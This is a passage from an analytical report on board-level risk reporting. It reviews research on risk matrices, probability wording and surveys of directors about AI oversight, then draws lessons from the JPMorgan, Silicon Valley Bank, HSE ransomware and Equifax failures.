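Asking directors which format they prefer would be a poor way to choose one. In the second experiment, 42% of participants preferred the 1 to 5 labels and 35% preferred the new labels, which had produced better answers. Participants who had used the new labels were evenly split, so some of the resistance probably comes from unfamiliarity.

### Colour

Sutherland later tested colour with Ruri Protopopescu. Their leaflet on both sets of studies, *Can you use risk matrices to make rational decisions?*, reports that people choosing which risk to reduce were biased towards changes that moved a risk from one colour to another. Highly numerate people were the most likely to show this bias. The leaflet gives no sample sizes or effect sizes and describes the colour paper as under review, so it supports little beyond the direction of the effect.

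The insurer's matrix shows how such a bias could cost money. Suppose one control would reduce the frequency of a £20 million event from 1.5 times a year to 0.75. That saves £15 million a year on average, but the score only falls from 25 to 20, and the cell stays red. Another control would reduce the frequency of a £5 million event from 0.6 times a year to 0.4. That saves £1 million a year on average, and the score falls from 16 to 12, which turns the cell amber. A board drawn to changes of colour would pay for the second control, and a manager who knows this has a reason to propose it.

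Directors who chose the colours themselves may want to move a risk out of red for its own sake, but that hardly justifies passing over a saving fifteen times as large. Sutherland and Protopopescu recommend leaving colour out when the aim is to inform rather than persuade. Few people who write board packs would say they aim to persuade, but a manager asking for a budget may well be trying to.

This bias concerns the boundary between colours. The evidence is mixed for the separate, popular idea that red itself alarms people or clouds their thinking. *Beyond Associations Between Color and Emotion*, a review of colour experiments, examined one well-known set of studies in which people briefly saw red before a test of ability. Of 50 results, 28 showed no effect and 7 were mixed. Changing the palette from red to purple would therefore probably not help much, because the boundaries would remain.

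### Words

Many board papers describe a risk as "low" or "unlikely" without using a matrix. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, explain that a forecaster can give a single value ("a 0.5 chance"), a range ("between 0.3 and 0.6") or a phrase ("not very likely"). A phrase is the easiest to write and to agree on, partly because people can accept the same wording while interpreting it differently.

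In the 1950s, the CIA's office of national estimates warned that an attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who ran the office, asked the analysts behind the estimate what odds they had in mind. Although they had all approved the same sentence, their answers ranged from a 20% chance of an attack to an 80% chance. Sutherland and colleagues still cite this spread as a warning against verbal ratings.

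Defining probability words does not always lead readers to interpret them as intended. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, defines these words in its reports. "Very likely", for example, means a probability above 90%. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) showed people sentences from the IPCC's 2007 report and asked for their lowest, best and highest estimates of the probability the writers had intended. The estimates differed significantly from the official meanings, even among people who had the definitions in front of them.

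Budescu (2016), in a summary for an IPCC meeting, reported that in every sample the public read the statements as less extreme than the writers intended, and much closer to 50%. So people tend to think a "very likely" event is less certain, and a "very unlikely" one more probable, than the scientists do.

A verbal rating of a rare catastrophe doesn't necessarily make a board complacent, because a director may well take "very unlikely" to mean something more probable than the risk team meant. But the phrase doesn't distinguish one small chance from another. If a company defines a term as "less than 10%", it covers both one chance in 11 and one in a million, which is range compression in words. Labels such as Anthropic's "very low" and "low" have the same problem unless they come with a number or a definition.

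A reanalysis of the 2009 answers by Budescu, Broomell and Por found that negatively worded terms made people's estimates worse. This is a problem for risk reports, which largely concern events that are "unlikely" or "improbable". A risk team could instead write that a safeguard is "very likely to hold", although a director might distrust such positive wording.

Printing the number next to the word seems to work better than defining the word elsewhere. In later experiments, one group read IPCC statements with the usual table of definitions, while another saw the range inside the sentence, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)". Budescu calls the second format "highly beneficial". Part of this benefit may be copying, since readers who are asked for a number can repeat the one they have just read. Copying shows that they noticed the definition, which is more than the table achieved, but not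 that they would make better decisions.

The matrix experiments found no such overall benefit from moving the key into the display. This may be because readers who see a "4" on an unfamiliar grid have to consult the key wherever it is, whereas everybody has some idea of what "likely" means and can read on without checking. If so, companies should worry most about the definitions of ordinary words, because directors are least likely to look those up.

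### People who fill in the matrix

The readers discussed so far were interpreting ratings that other people had assigned. The people who assign ratings also disagree with each other, and even a reader who understood the ratings perfectly could not correct for that.

In *Are We Objective?*, Kosovac, Davidson and Malano (2019) asked 77 professionals at four Melbourne water authorities to score the risk of the same seven fictional projects. All the participants had authority over water projects and had done risk assessments before. Each used their own employer's scoring guide, which combined likelihood and consequence into a score of up to 25 and a rating of low, medium, high or extreme.

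The simplest project was replacing a pipe along a busy road, which is routine work for a water authority. Its scores ranged from 1 (low) to 20 (extreme), with an average of 6.7 (medium). Scores for turning recycled water into drinking water ranged from 2 to 25. Kosovac and colleagues also estimated the range that would contain about 95% of scores for each project. For six of the seven projects, that range went from low to extreme.

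Those estimated ranges are rough, and on two projects they run past 25, the top of the scale. But even the narrower ranges, meant to contain about two-thirds of scores, cover three of the four ratings on six projects.

The safety researchers David Provan and Drew Rae examined the study in *How subjective is technical risk assessment?*, an episode of their podcast. They point out that the participants had only a couple of paragraphs about each project and had to imagine the rest. One person may have pictured experienced contractors and a closed road, and another a rushed job in traffic. Better descriptions would presumably have narrowed the spread. The four authorities also used slightly different guides, but this does not fully explain the disagreement, because the scores for every project still varied widely within a single authority, even with the outliers removed.

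Ball and Watt (2013), in *Further thoughts on the utility of risk matrices*, studied ratings of public leisure activities and found that assessors could rate the same hazard vastly differently, and that the scatter stayed high after lengthy reflection and learning. They trace it to differences in worldview and belief that assessors seldom state. This counts against Talbot's hope that clear definitions would bring separate teams to similar scores. Definitions can specify what "major" means in pounds, but arguments about AI are often about how much to trust a new technology, which definitions can't settle.

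Companies usually hide this disagreement by merging the ratings. A board told that the pipe project scored 6.7 would see an ordinary medium risk and not learn that one professional had scored it 20. That person may have been careless or may have known something about the road, and a director who saw the spread could ask. Disagreement between raters also makes a change in a rating from one quarter to the next ambiguous, because a new analyst can move a cell from amber to red without any change in the risk.

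Kutej, Rass and Alexandrowicz (2025), in *Comparing Traditional and Graphical Risk Matrices*, tested a way for raters to show their doubt. Healthcare professionals assessed identical scenarios twice, once on an ordinary matrix and once by drawing a box that covered a range of likelihoods and impacts. The two methods gave systematically different results, especially for probability, and occupational groups differed from one another. This shows that the form can change what an expert reports, as it did at the insurer. The comparison cannot show which method was more accurate, because the scenarios had no known correct answer.

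A company still has to combine the boxes the experts chose, and *A comparative overview of aggregation methods of a graphical risk assessment* compares ways of doing so at a provider of critical infrastructure. Whichever method the company uses, printing numbers beside the words will help a director understand what the analyst meant, but it will not make the analyst's rating more accurate. To improve accuracy, the company needs to have several people score the risk separately before they meet, and to keep their answers.

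### From the public to the boardroom

None of these studies recruited company directors or asked about AI. The healthcare professionals come closest to directors because they judge risks at work, but they filled in matrices rather than reading them. The findings may apply less well to a board if directors differ from the public in ways that affect how they understand these formats.

Experience with risk matrices seems to matter less than one might expect. In the second matrix experiment, 369 participants had used them before. Those who saw the usual labels averaged 7.9 out of 18, compared with 7.6 for all participants who saw those labels. The new labels raised the experienced group's average to 9.9. But only 32 of the 369 used matrices often, so the result is weak evidence about how a director who has chaired a risk committee for ten years would score.

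Directors are probably also more numerate than the average adult. In the matrix experiments, numerate people tended to compare risks better, so a board might score above 7.6. In the colour studies, however, numerate people were the most prone to bias. Kent's analysts were experts who had helped choose the wording, so their disagreement is the best reason to expect trouble with verbal ratings in a boardroom.

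Directors have less time than participants in the matrix experiments, who typically spent over 20 minutes on the whole survey and saw one or two risks per display. At the reading speed that Board Intelligence reports, a director spends two minutes on a page, which may show ten risks. Participants also began with an explanation of the scale, which many board packs leave out. However, participants were paid £1.40 or £2.20 regardless of their answers, so they had little reason to try hard, while a director who misreads a serious risk may have to explain the mistake in court.

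The largest difference between these experiments and a board meeting is that directors can ask questions, which no participant could. Asking "how many times a year is that?" would clear up most of the misreadings in these experiments, but people seldom notice that they have misread something. If one director takes "unlikely" to mean 30% and another takes it to mean 3%, neither senses a misunderstanding, so neither has a reason to ask. The experiments are therefore better evidence of what directors believe at the start of a meeting than of what they decide by the end.

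A board could find out how much its members' interpretations differ by repeating Kent's exercise, which takes about five minutes. At the insurer, each director would write down how many successful attacks a year they take "amber" to mean. The risk team would then read out its own figure.

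## What surveys of directors measure

Unlike the experiments on matrices and words, surveys reach sitting directors. Consultancies and membership bodies question hundreds of them every year, but mostly ask for their opinions about the board, which have no right or wrong answer.

### How directors rate their information

PwC's *2026 Annual Corporate Directors Survey* (2026) is the survey closest to the subject of board papers. PwC, an accounting and consulting firm, surveyed roughly 600 directors of US listed companies. *El 82% de los consejeros ve deficiente o nula la información* (2026), by the Spanish news agency Europa Press, reports that 82% of the directors rated the metrics linking AI's results and risks to business performance as fair or poor, or said they received none. The figure was 75% for information on AI investments and their returns, and 69% for information on workforce readiness.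 Directors were more satisfied with information on AI strategy, which 46% rated good or excellent.

The 82% combines three answers, counting directors who answered "fair" along with those who said their metrics were poor or non-existent. Directors with fair metrics have something to work with, unlike those with none. The agency's headline, which translates roughly as "82% of directors see the information as poor or non-existent", doesn't mention that the figure includes "fair" answers.

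The item also covers results, risks and business performance together. A director whose board pack contained excellent safety test results, but nothing on how they might affect earnings, could honestly answer "poor". The figure is therefore good evidence that most directors want better AI reporting, but weaker evidence about risk reporting specifically.

The National Association of Corporate Directors (NACD) asked about boards' actions rather than about quality. Of 146 respondents from listed companies, 49% reported that their board had assessed the risks of AI, 23% that it had audited where the company used AI, and 6% that it had established metrics for management reporting. That 6% is nine people, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 11%. At private companies, ten of 65 respondents (15%) reported that their board had established such metrics. These figures are not the share of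 boards that receive AI metrics, because a board whose managers already supplied good metrics had no reason to tick this box.

The same table implies that at least 39 respondents reported a risk assessment but no audit of where the company used AI. Some of those companies may already have had an inventory, but others were presumably assessing only the tools they knew about.

NACD also asked which factor was most critical to effective oversight of AI. Of the 163 people who answered, 26% chose director education, 25% chose appropriate information and metrics, and 25% chose a management team with the right expertise. The first and third answers were only three people apart. Only 17% chose agenda time, although most boards had set aside agenda time.

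### How executives rate their boards

Executives provide the reporting that directors receive. PwC and the Conference Board, a business research group, surveyed 524 senior executives at US listed companies in late 2025 for PwC's *Board effectiveness* (2026). Overall, 41% rated their board excellent or good. The share was 95% among executives who were board members themselves, 71% among those who attended every meeting, 26% among those who attended some, and 17% among those who rarely dealt with the board.

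PwC suggests that closer contact may give executives a more nuanced view. That is possible, but the 95% figure comes from people rating their own work. Executives who get on well with the board may also attend more of its meetings, and those who rarely meet the directors are partly guessing.

When PwC asked executives what management could do to make the board more effective, the most common answer, from 32%, was to be more transparent about key risks or internal challenges. Senior executives supply much of what a board hears, so this is partly a criticism of their own reporting, although each may have been thinking of a colleague. Among the 203 executives who dealt with the audit committee, 27% wanted it to challenge the results of risk assessments more rigorously.

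The 82% of directors and 32% of executives were answering different questions. The directors were rating AI metrics, while the executives were choosing from a list of general improvements and could tick several. The gap between the percentages therefore doesn't measure disagreement, and the two groups might agree entirely. Still, both groups have complaints, so it seems unlikely that directors are just hard to please.

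Some of the most striking figures depend heavily on how the question was worded. PwC reports that 99% of executives think boards should use AI in their oversight. The survey asked in which ways the board "could best leverage AI" and offered a list of uses. The 99% is everyone except the 1% who picked "I do not think the board should use AI", so it doesn't distinguish an executive who would let a chatbot draft the agenda from one who wants AI to test the company's strategy.

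### Time on the agenda

Estimates of how often boards discuss AI vary widely, mainly because the sponsors counted different things. The figures below come from NACD's *2025 Public Company Board Practices and Oversight Survey* (2025), Deloitte's *Progress on AI in the boardroom but room to accelerate*, Protiviti's *Only 26% of Directors Discuss AI at Every Board Meeting* (2026) and Board Practices Quarterly's *Artificial intelligence (AI) revisited* (2025). Protiviti is a consultancy, and its partner in the survey, BoardProspects, runs a recruitment marketplace for directors.

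| Survey | Who answered | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NACD | Directors and others serving boards of listed companies | Board sets aside time for the full board to discuss AI | Over 62% |
| Deloitte | Respondents to a global boardroom survey | AI is not on the board agenda | 31%, down from 45% |
| Protiviti | 772 directors and executives worldwide | Board discusses AI at every meeting | 26% |
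| Board Practices Quarterly | 56 respondents | AI is on the agenda at every regular board meeting | 0% of large companies, 13% of mid-sized ones |

With so few responses, the 13% in the last row is probably about three people. Comparisons over time are also uncertain. NACD's *2025 Private Company Board Practices and Oversight Survey* (2025) compares the 62% of respondents who set aside agenda time for AI in 2025 with the 23% who said in 2023 that AI featured regularly in board conversations. A respondent whose board had discussed AI once could answer yes to the newer question but not to the older one, so some of the rise may come from the change in wording.

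Protiviti also links agenda time to financial success. Among respondents who reported a high return on AI spending, 63% said that AI was on the agenda at every meeting, compared with 13% of those who reported a low return. In the press release, an executive of BoardProspects concludes that boards which treat AI as a standing priority "create the conditions for better governance and sustainable value creation". But the return is each respondent's own impression, not an accounting figure, and a respondent who is enthusiastic about AI could overstate both the return and the agenda time. Success may also lead to more agenda time, since a company whose AI projects have started to make money has more to discuss.

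The summary of the full report, Protiviti's *The Board's AI Moment* (2026), also reverses one of the report's results. According to the summary, 95% of organisations that are confident about integrating AI see high returns, but the chart a few pages later shows that 95% of respondents with high returns are confident. Only 18% of respondents reported high returns, while 58% were confident, so about 29% of confident respondents had high returns (0.95 × 18 ÷ 58). A director who read only the key findings would think that confident organisations almost always see high returns.

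### Skill, as directors see it

PwC's best-known figure is that 71% of directors say their board needs to strengthen its AI skills. The question asked which skills the board as a whole needed to strengthen and let directors choose up to three. PwC's guide for boards says 71% called AI the capability "most in need of strengthening", although the figure would also include a director who put AI third. Deloitte reports that 66% of respondents said their boards had "limited to no knowledge or experience" of AI, down from 79%. *Governance of AI* (Marks, Abrash and Probst, 2025) similarly rewords this finding, reporting that 66% say their boards "don't know enough about AI", but a board with limited knowledge might know enough for a company that barely uses AI.

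PwC also asked directors who wanted a colleague replaced to give their reasons. Of the 299 who answered, 39% cited insufficient expertise, up from 21% of 332 in 2025. The rise is probably too large to be due to chance. PwC calls this "the primary reason", but directors could tick as many reasons as they liked. Those who cited it make up about a fifth of all directors surveyed, and the missing expertise may not concern AI. Directors also do not seem to give expertise much weight when recruiting. Only 27% called specialised expertise very important in choosing the next board member, while 81% said so of fit with the board's culture.

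PwC, Deloitte and Protiviti all advise boards, and NACD trains directors, so a shortage of AI skills is good for their business. After citing the 71% figure, PwC's guide suggests education sessions and certification programmes, among other things. Directors have little reason to criticise their own boards, so the sponsors' interest is more likely to affect the choice of questions and the phrasing of headlines than the truth of the answers.

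A larger problem is that self-ratings don't show whether a board understands AI. Learning about a subject often shows people how much they had missed, so a better-informed board could rate itself lower. Deloitte treats the fall from 79% to 66% as progress, and it may be, but growing overconfidence would produce the same change. In Protiviti's survey, 20% of respondents at companies just starting with AI named managing AI risks as a main obstacle, compared with 56% at the most advanced companies. The advanced companies may face more risk or may have learned to recognize more of it.

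Journalists can easily report opinions like these as findings about what directors understand. Hodge (2026), in *Boards put AI investments at risk due to lack of knowledge*, introduces the PwC survey by stating that directors "don't understand how the technology works". That may well be true of many of them, but ticking "AI" on a list of skills doesn't show that a director lacks this understanding.

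### Incidents that reached the top

In September 2026, the polling firm Censuswide surveyed 3,221 executives for IBM, all at organisations with 1,000 or more employees in six European countries, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. *AI incidents reach senior leaders while governance changes lag, IBM survey finds* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that four in five said an AI incident had reached their board or senior leadership team in the past year. Of those organisations, 40% had changed their AI governance policy or framework in response, which is about a third of the whole sample.

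The result is hard to use here because "board or senior leadership" covers both incidents that went no further than the chief executive and incidents that the directors debated. IBM also defines an incident broadly, to include failures of AI agents, exposed data, wrong decisions and security breaches. Nordqvist points out that a company that left its policy alone may still have fixed the software or retrained its staff. Nordqvist also notes that IBM has a commercial interest, since it sells AI and consulting.

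If the figures are roughly right, serious news about AI is often reported upwards in large companies. The figures don't show what form those reports took. A respondent could have answered yes even if the report was only a line on a slide reading "one AI incident, resolved".

### A question with a right answer

Agenda time, confidence, self-rated skill and satisfaction with reports could all increase without any director understanding a report better. Asking directors whether their reports are clear would not show whether they understand them either, because in the matrix experiments more people preferred the familiar labels, even though those labels had produced worse answers.

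A survey company could test comprehension by giving directors a short report and asking what it supports. Suppose that half of a sample, chosen at random, read the insurer's entry as it stood in the board pack, "AI and automation: amber, stable". The other half read this: "Three of 200 hostile test emails succeeded (95% interval 0.3% to 4.3%). We expect 48 hostile emails a year. All test emails were in English, without attachments." Everyone then answers the same question:

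*If hostile emails resemble those in the test, how many successful attacks a year should the company expect?*

- *Fewer than 0.1*
- *Between about 0.15 and 2*
- *More than 5*
- *The report does not give enough information to say*

The correct answer is the last option for directors who read "amber, stable" and the second for those who read the figures. A director in the first group who picks a number has inferred a figure that the colour does not give. Each director would also state how sure they were, from 25% (a guess among four options) to 100%. If directors who say they are 90% sure are right only half the time, their confidence is a poor measure of their understanding. With 600 directors, about as many as PwC surveyed, the difference between the two groups' scores would have a margin of error of about 8 percentage points.

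Some may object that directors do not need to do sums because they can ask the risk team. To allow for this, the survey could include an open question about what the director would want to know before approving the launch. Scorers who did not know which version each director had read would then count how many directors asked about attachments, other languages or the estimate of 48 emails. Asking about attachments may make a director more useful to the insurer than getting the arithmetic right.

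Such a survey would still have gaps. Directors who agree to take a test may be more confident than those who decline, and a membership body may be reluctant to publish its members' scores. The survey would also reveal little about frontier AI companies, because there are too few of them to affect the average in any large survey.

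## Official inquiries into failures at banks and in cybersecurity

After a serious corporate failure, investigators can compare the papers that directors read with the emails, models and audit reports that staff kept, a comparison that no survey offers. The four failures below occurred at two banks, a health service and a credit reference company. None involved AI, but in each case staff had measured or described a weakness well before it did serious harm.

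### JPMorgan and the halved risk figure

In 2012 JPMorgan Chase, the largest bank in the United States, lost at least $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on how likely companies are to default on their debts. One trader in London had built positions so large that rivals called him the London Whale. He worked for the bank's Chief Investment Office, which invested deposits the bank had not lent out.

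JPMorgan monitored the office partly through value at risk (VaR), an estimate of the most that a portfolio should lose on an ordinary day. The bank used a 95% threshold, so a VaR of $66 million meant that losses were estimated to exceed that amount on about one trading day in 20, but it did not show by how much.

Two reports from 2013 reconstruct what happened to that figure: *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades*, by the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, and the report of the bank's own Management Task Force. In mid-January 2012 the investment office exceeded its VaR limit of $95 million and pushed the whole bank over its limit of $125 million for four days in a row. Senior executives, including the chief executive, Jamie Dimon, temporarily raised the bank's limit to $140 million. By the end of the month the office had a new VaR model, which gave a figure of $66 million for 27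 January, compared with $132 million under the old model for the same positions. The traders kept buying, and the portfolio grew from a net $51 billion at the start of the year to $157 billion at the end of March.

People in the investment office believed that the old model overstated their risk, and the bank's model reviewers approved the new one. But the task force found that the new model ran on spreadsheets that staff updated by copying and pasting, and that one formula was wrong. The formula should have divided the change in a rate by the average of the old and new values, but it divided by their sum. If a rate rose from 100 to 104, the correct calculation was 4 ÷ 102, or 3.9%, while the spreadsheet calculated 4 ÷ 204, or 2.0%. The error halved every movement, so the market appeared much less volatile than it was. The task force also found signs that the reviewers had rushed under pressure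 from the investment office and may have missed flaws as a result.

In April the bank told investors that the office's average VaR for the first quarter was $67 million, and did not mention the new model. In May it went back to the old model and restated the average as $129 million. A director who relied on the first figure would have had no reason to suspect that the portfolio had tripled.

VaR was one of several measures, and some of the others did give warning. The Senate staff counted more than 330 breaches of the office's risk limits and advisory thresholds between January and April. The office exceeded one limit, on its sensitivity to small changes in the cost of insuring debt, by 100% in January and by more than 1,000% in mid-April. Another model projected that the portfolio could lose $6.3 billion in a year, and a senior risk manager dismissed the result as "garbage". A breach of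 a key risk indicator is supposed to make somebody reduce the risk or tell a superior, but at JPMorgan breaches mostly led to arguments about whether the indicator was any good.

Little of this reached the directors. According to CFO, a magazine for finance executives, the task force found that the problem had not been escalated from the investment office to the bank's senior management and board. Regulators later reached similar conclusions. The SEC's *JPMorgan Chase Agrees to Pay $200 Million and Admits Wrongdoing* (2013), a press release from the US markets regulator, sets these out, along with JPMorgan's admission of some of the facts. By late April 2012, senior managers knew that JPMorgan's investment bank used far more conservative prices for the same derivatives, and that those prices would have added about $750 million to the office's first-quarter losses. They also knew that trading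 partners valued some positions at $500 million less than the office did. Some executives were reluctant to sign the internal certificates that supported the accounts. The audit committee was not adequately informed of these facts before the bank filed its quarterly report.

The admissions concern how the traders valued their positions that spring, not the change of model in January. The Federal Reserve's *JPMorgan Chase & Co. to pay $200 million* (2013) announces a separate penalty on broader grounds, including the bank's failure to properly inform its board of weaknesses that managers had already identified in its risk-management systems.

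The recommendations of the directors' own review give some idea of what their papers had lacked. JPMorgan Chase's *Form 8-K* (2013), a filing to investors, lists recommendations for clearer presentations to the board's risk committee, and for more systematic reports on how the bank approved its models, set its limits and responded when somebody exceeded them. Directors have an interest in concluding that managers told them too little, because the alternative is that they paid too little attention. The regulators' findings make the directors' conclusion more believable, but don't rule out the alternative. The task force, according to CFO, thought that Dimon "could have better tested his reliance on what he was told", and much the same criticism could apply to the board.

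Printing both models' results side by side in the report for a few months would have been a small change, and it might have helped. Readers would have seen $66 million next to $132 million and wanted to know why the figures differed.

### Silicon Valley Bank and the loyal depositors

Silicon Valley Bank also brought a measure back within its limit by changing the calculation. The bank mainly served technology start-ups and their investors, and had invested much of their money in long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. On 9 March 2023, customers withdrew more than $40 billion, and regulators closed the bank the next day.

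The Federal Reserve (2023), which had supervised the bank, published a review that April. Its first conclusion was that the bank's board and management had failed to manage their risks. The next two were that the Federal Reserve's own supervisors had underestimated the bank's vulnerability as it grew, and had then done too little about the weaknesses they found.

One of the bank's measures was the economic value of equity, which is the value of its assets at current interest rates minus the value of its debts. The bank set a limit on how far this measure could fall if rates rose. The result depends heavily on how long the bank assumes depositors will leave their money in place. A deposit that pays little interest is a cheap loan to the bank, and it becomes more valuable when other borrowing gets more expensive. If the bank assumes that depositors will stay for years, this gain offsets much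 of the loss on its bonds.

A hypothetical example shows how much difference the assumption makes. A bank has £100 billion of bonds and £90 billion of deposits, so its equity is £10 billion. The bonds lose 5% of their value when interest rates rise by one percentage point. Under the bank's risk limit, a rise of that size may reduce its equity by no more than 20%.

| How long depositors stay | Loss on bonds | Gain from cheap deposits | Fall in equity | Within the 20% limit? |
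|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | £5.0 billion | £0.9 billion | 41% | No |
| 4 years | £5.0 billion | £3.6 billion | 14% | Yes |

The bonds and the customers are the same in both rows. Somebody can get from the first row to the second just by changing a number in the model.

Silicon Valley Bank had exceeded its limit on interest-rate risk on and off since 2017. In April 2022 it began to assume that deposits would stay for longer, which improved its measured risk without reducing the actual risk. A consultant's study and the bank's own analysis gave the change some support, but the Federal Reserve's reviewers considered it inadequate. Deposits had grown so fast that there was little history to learn from, and rising rates give customers a reason to move their money. Managers also made the assumptions less severe in a test of liquidity, the bank's ability to find cash when depositors want it.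 The bank finally closed because of its weak liquidity.

The reviewers found that management did not give the board adequate information about the bank's risks. Updates to directors did not properly highlight the liquidity problems until November 2022, about four months before the collapse, although conditions had been worsening for some time. The bank also had no chief risk officer for about eight months of that year. The reviewers still criticised the board for failing to hold managers to account. The limit had existed for years, and the bank had been exceeding it long before anybody changed the assumption.

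A company may have good reasons to change a risk measure. Directors usually can't judge the mathematics, but they can look at when the change was made. JPMorgan and Silicon Valley Bank each changed a measure that was over its limit, and the change brought it back under. A new method is easier to trust if the company adopted it while the old figure was well within its limit.

AI developers probably have to change their measures more often than banks do, because a test is of little use once every new model scores near the top. Suppose a developer must add protections once its model scores 60% on a set of cybersecurity tasks. The model scores 58%, and the developer switches to a harder set, on which the same model scores 35%. The switch may be sensible, but if the limit stays at 60%, the board will see the margin grow from two points to 25 even though the model is just as capable as before.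 The developer should set a new limit for the new test and report scores on both tests for a while.

### Ireland's health service and the red rating

The banks' figures looked better than they should have. Ireland's Health Service Executive (HSE), which runs the country's public health service, rated cyber risk as high, which was reasonable.

On 14 May 2021, criminals attacked the HSE with Conti ransomware, software that locks an organisation's files until it pays. The attack affected more than 80% of the HSE's computer systems, and 31 of its 54 acute hospitals cancelled services including surgery and radiotherapy, according to The Stack, a technology news site. The US health department, HHS, said full recovery took four months.

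The HSE's board, chief executive and management team commissioned an independent review from PwC (HSE, 2021). According to the review, the corporate risk register had rated cybersecurity a high risk since early 2019. At the time of the attack, the risk scored 16 out of 25, the product of a likelihood of 4 ("likely", which the HSE defined as a 75% probability) and an impact of 4 ("major"). The HSE reviewed its ratings every quarter.

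The register had listed a major event as likely. The reviewers found that staff had presented IT risks to the board several times, but had not fully conveyed how serious the exposure was, given how vulnerable the HSE's systems were. Nobody had compared the risk with a defined risk appetite. The HSE had made little progress on known weaknesses over several years.

Directors would have learned much more from those weaknesses than from the score. The Stack reports that no single executive or manager was responsible for cybersecurity, and that the HSE had no documented plan for recovering from a large ransomware attack, apart from plans for the system that controls user accounts. About 30,000 of its computers ran Windows 7, which Microsoft had stopped supporting for most customers. A director could act on any of these facts, for example by asking for a named executive or a tested recovery plan,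 whereas a score of 16 does not suggest any particular action. The directors may also have grown used to the score, since a rating that has been red for two years without an attack can start to look normal, but this is a guess.

Warnings also stalled among technical staff. An employee opened a malicious attachment on 18 March, eight weeks before the ransomware ran. Antivirus software on that computer detected the attackers' tools on 31 March but was set only to record them, not to block them. The day before the attack, the antivirus supplier emailed the HSE's security team about threats on at least 16 systems, and the team had the servers restarted. A better quarterly report might have led the board to pay for people who knew how to respond, although the report itself would not have helped with an email that needed a response within hours.

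PwC sells cybersecurity advice, and the HSE's directors had helped to commission the review, so both had some reason to welcome its finding that the directors had not fully understood their exposure. However, the risk score, the lack of an executive responsible for cybersecurity and the old computers are matters of record, and they show that an organisation can rate a risk red on its register and still do little about it.

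The same could easily happen with AI. The insurer's email agent also scored 16 before the deduction for controls. Without that deduction, directors would have read "AI and automation: red" and worried more, but they would not have learned what to do. They would have found it harder to ignore an entry that included the decision management wanted from them, such as "delay the launch until we have tested 2,000 emails".

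### Equifax and the audit nobody repeated

In 2017 hackers took data on about 148 million people from Equifax, one of the three large US companies that keep records of how people repay their debts. They got in through a flaw in Apache Struts, software that many companies use to build websites. The organisation behind the software had issued a fix in March, two months before the hackers began taking data, according to a Fortune (2018) article on an investigation by a House of Representatives committee. The attack lasted 76 days.

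Equifax's own auditors had described the weakness behind its data breach two years before the breach happened. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, which also investigated JPMorgan, reported in *How Equifax Neglected Cybersecurity and Suffered a Devastating Data Breach* that the company had no separate policy on patching, or installing security fixes, until 2015. An audit that year found a backlog of more than 8,500 known vulnerabilities, over 1,000 of them on systems that outsiders could reach. The auditors also found that staff were missing the new policy's deadlines, that the company relied on an "honor system" to make sure people installed the fixes, and that it had no complete list of its own computer systems.

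Equifax did not carry out a follow-up audit to check for improvement, according to *US Senate delivers scathing report on Equifax breach* (Bushell-Embling, 2019). Senior managers did not regularly attend the monthly meetings where security staff reviewed current threats. The auditors considered the patching problems a company-wide failure, but the chief information officer, the executive in charge of the company's technology, told the Senate investigators that patching was a "lower level responsibility that was six levels down".

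In March 2017, Equifax's security team emailed more than 400 people about the Struts flaw. Company policy required staff to fix critical flaws within 48 hours. But the developer who knew that Equifax used the software was not on the mailing list, and his or her manager, who was, did not forward the message. Security staff then scanned the network for the flaw and missed it, an obvious risk when a company has no full list of its systems.

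The Senate evidence traces the audit findings as far as the executives but contains much less about what the directors read. It shows that the findings lost urgency on the way up, but not whether they reached the board or how they were presented there if they did. Directors could also have learned of them through internal audit, because an audit committee can ask the auditors for a list of serious findings that remain open, with the date of each and the date auditors last checked it. A finding from 2015 with no later check would have stood out on such a list by 2017.

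Equifax also suggests that numbers alone don't cure bad reporting. "More than 8,500 vulnerabilities" is far more specific than "amber", but it did not lead to a lasting repair. A large company always has some unpatched systems, so an executive who sees 8,500 without a comparison may not know whether to be alarmed. The number of overdue fixes on systems open to the internet, tracked monthly against a limit, would have been easier to judge. An AI developer's board would have much the same problem with a report of "412 open safety findings".

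### Rules for risk reports at banks

Bank regulators published rules for risk reporting before three of these four failures happened. During the financial crisis of 2008, many large banks could not quickly add up how much they stood to lose if a particular borrower or trading partner collapsed. In January 2013 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, where the world's main bank regulators agree on common standards, published its principles for risk data and risk reports, usually known as BCBS 239. Eleven of the 14 principles are for banks and three are for their supervisors, and the banks had three years to comply, according to GARP (2026), a membership body for risk managers.

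The first two principles for banks concern governance and computer systems. The next four concern the data, which must be accurate, complete, timely and adaptable to unexpected questions. The last five concern the reports, which must be accurate, comprehensive and clear, and must go to the right people often enough. Directors decide what information they need, and should tell management when a report does not provide it.

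Compliance has been poor. The Basel Committee (2023) examined 31 of the world's most important banks and found that all had more work to do, either to reach full compliance or to keep it. Walker and Erlandsson report in *Focusing your BCBS 239 effort* that only two complied fully. The committee published these results almost eight years after the original deadline. Forvis Mazars (2024), an accounting firm, notes that average scores for the accuracy and clarity of reports, the ratings that matter most to a director, both fell between 2019 and 2022. The fall may mean that reports deteriorated or that supervisors became stricter.

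No newer ratings have followed. The Basel Committee's newsletter *Implementation of the Principles for effective risk data aggregation and risk reporting* (January 2026) describes continuing problems but does not rate banks. Some banks still struggle to produce an accurate report at short notice in a crisis. Many find it hard to establish data lineage, the ability to trace a figure from its origin to its final use. Old systems and scattered databases make this harder, and tracing every figure by hand is expensive.

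Data lineage is perhaps the most useful of these ideas for AI reporting. With it, a director at the insurer who doubted the amber rating could have traced it back to the original test, and would have found on the way that the confidence interval was missing and the email volume was a guess. An insurer with one AI agent could record all this on a single page, while a global bank has to trace millions of figures.

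The principles would have done less to correct a convenient assumption, since Silicon Valley Bank could have traced every deposit perfectly and still assumed that its customers would stay for years. The bank was also not on the list of global banks for which the Basel Committee wrote the principles. There seems to be no published evidence that banks that comply fail less often, and this would be hard to establish with only two compliant banks.

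### Hindsight and the companies nobody investigated

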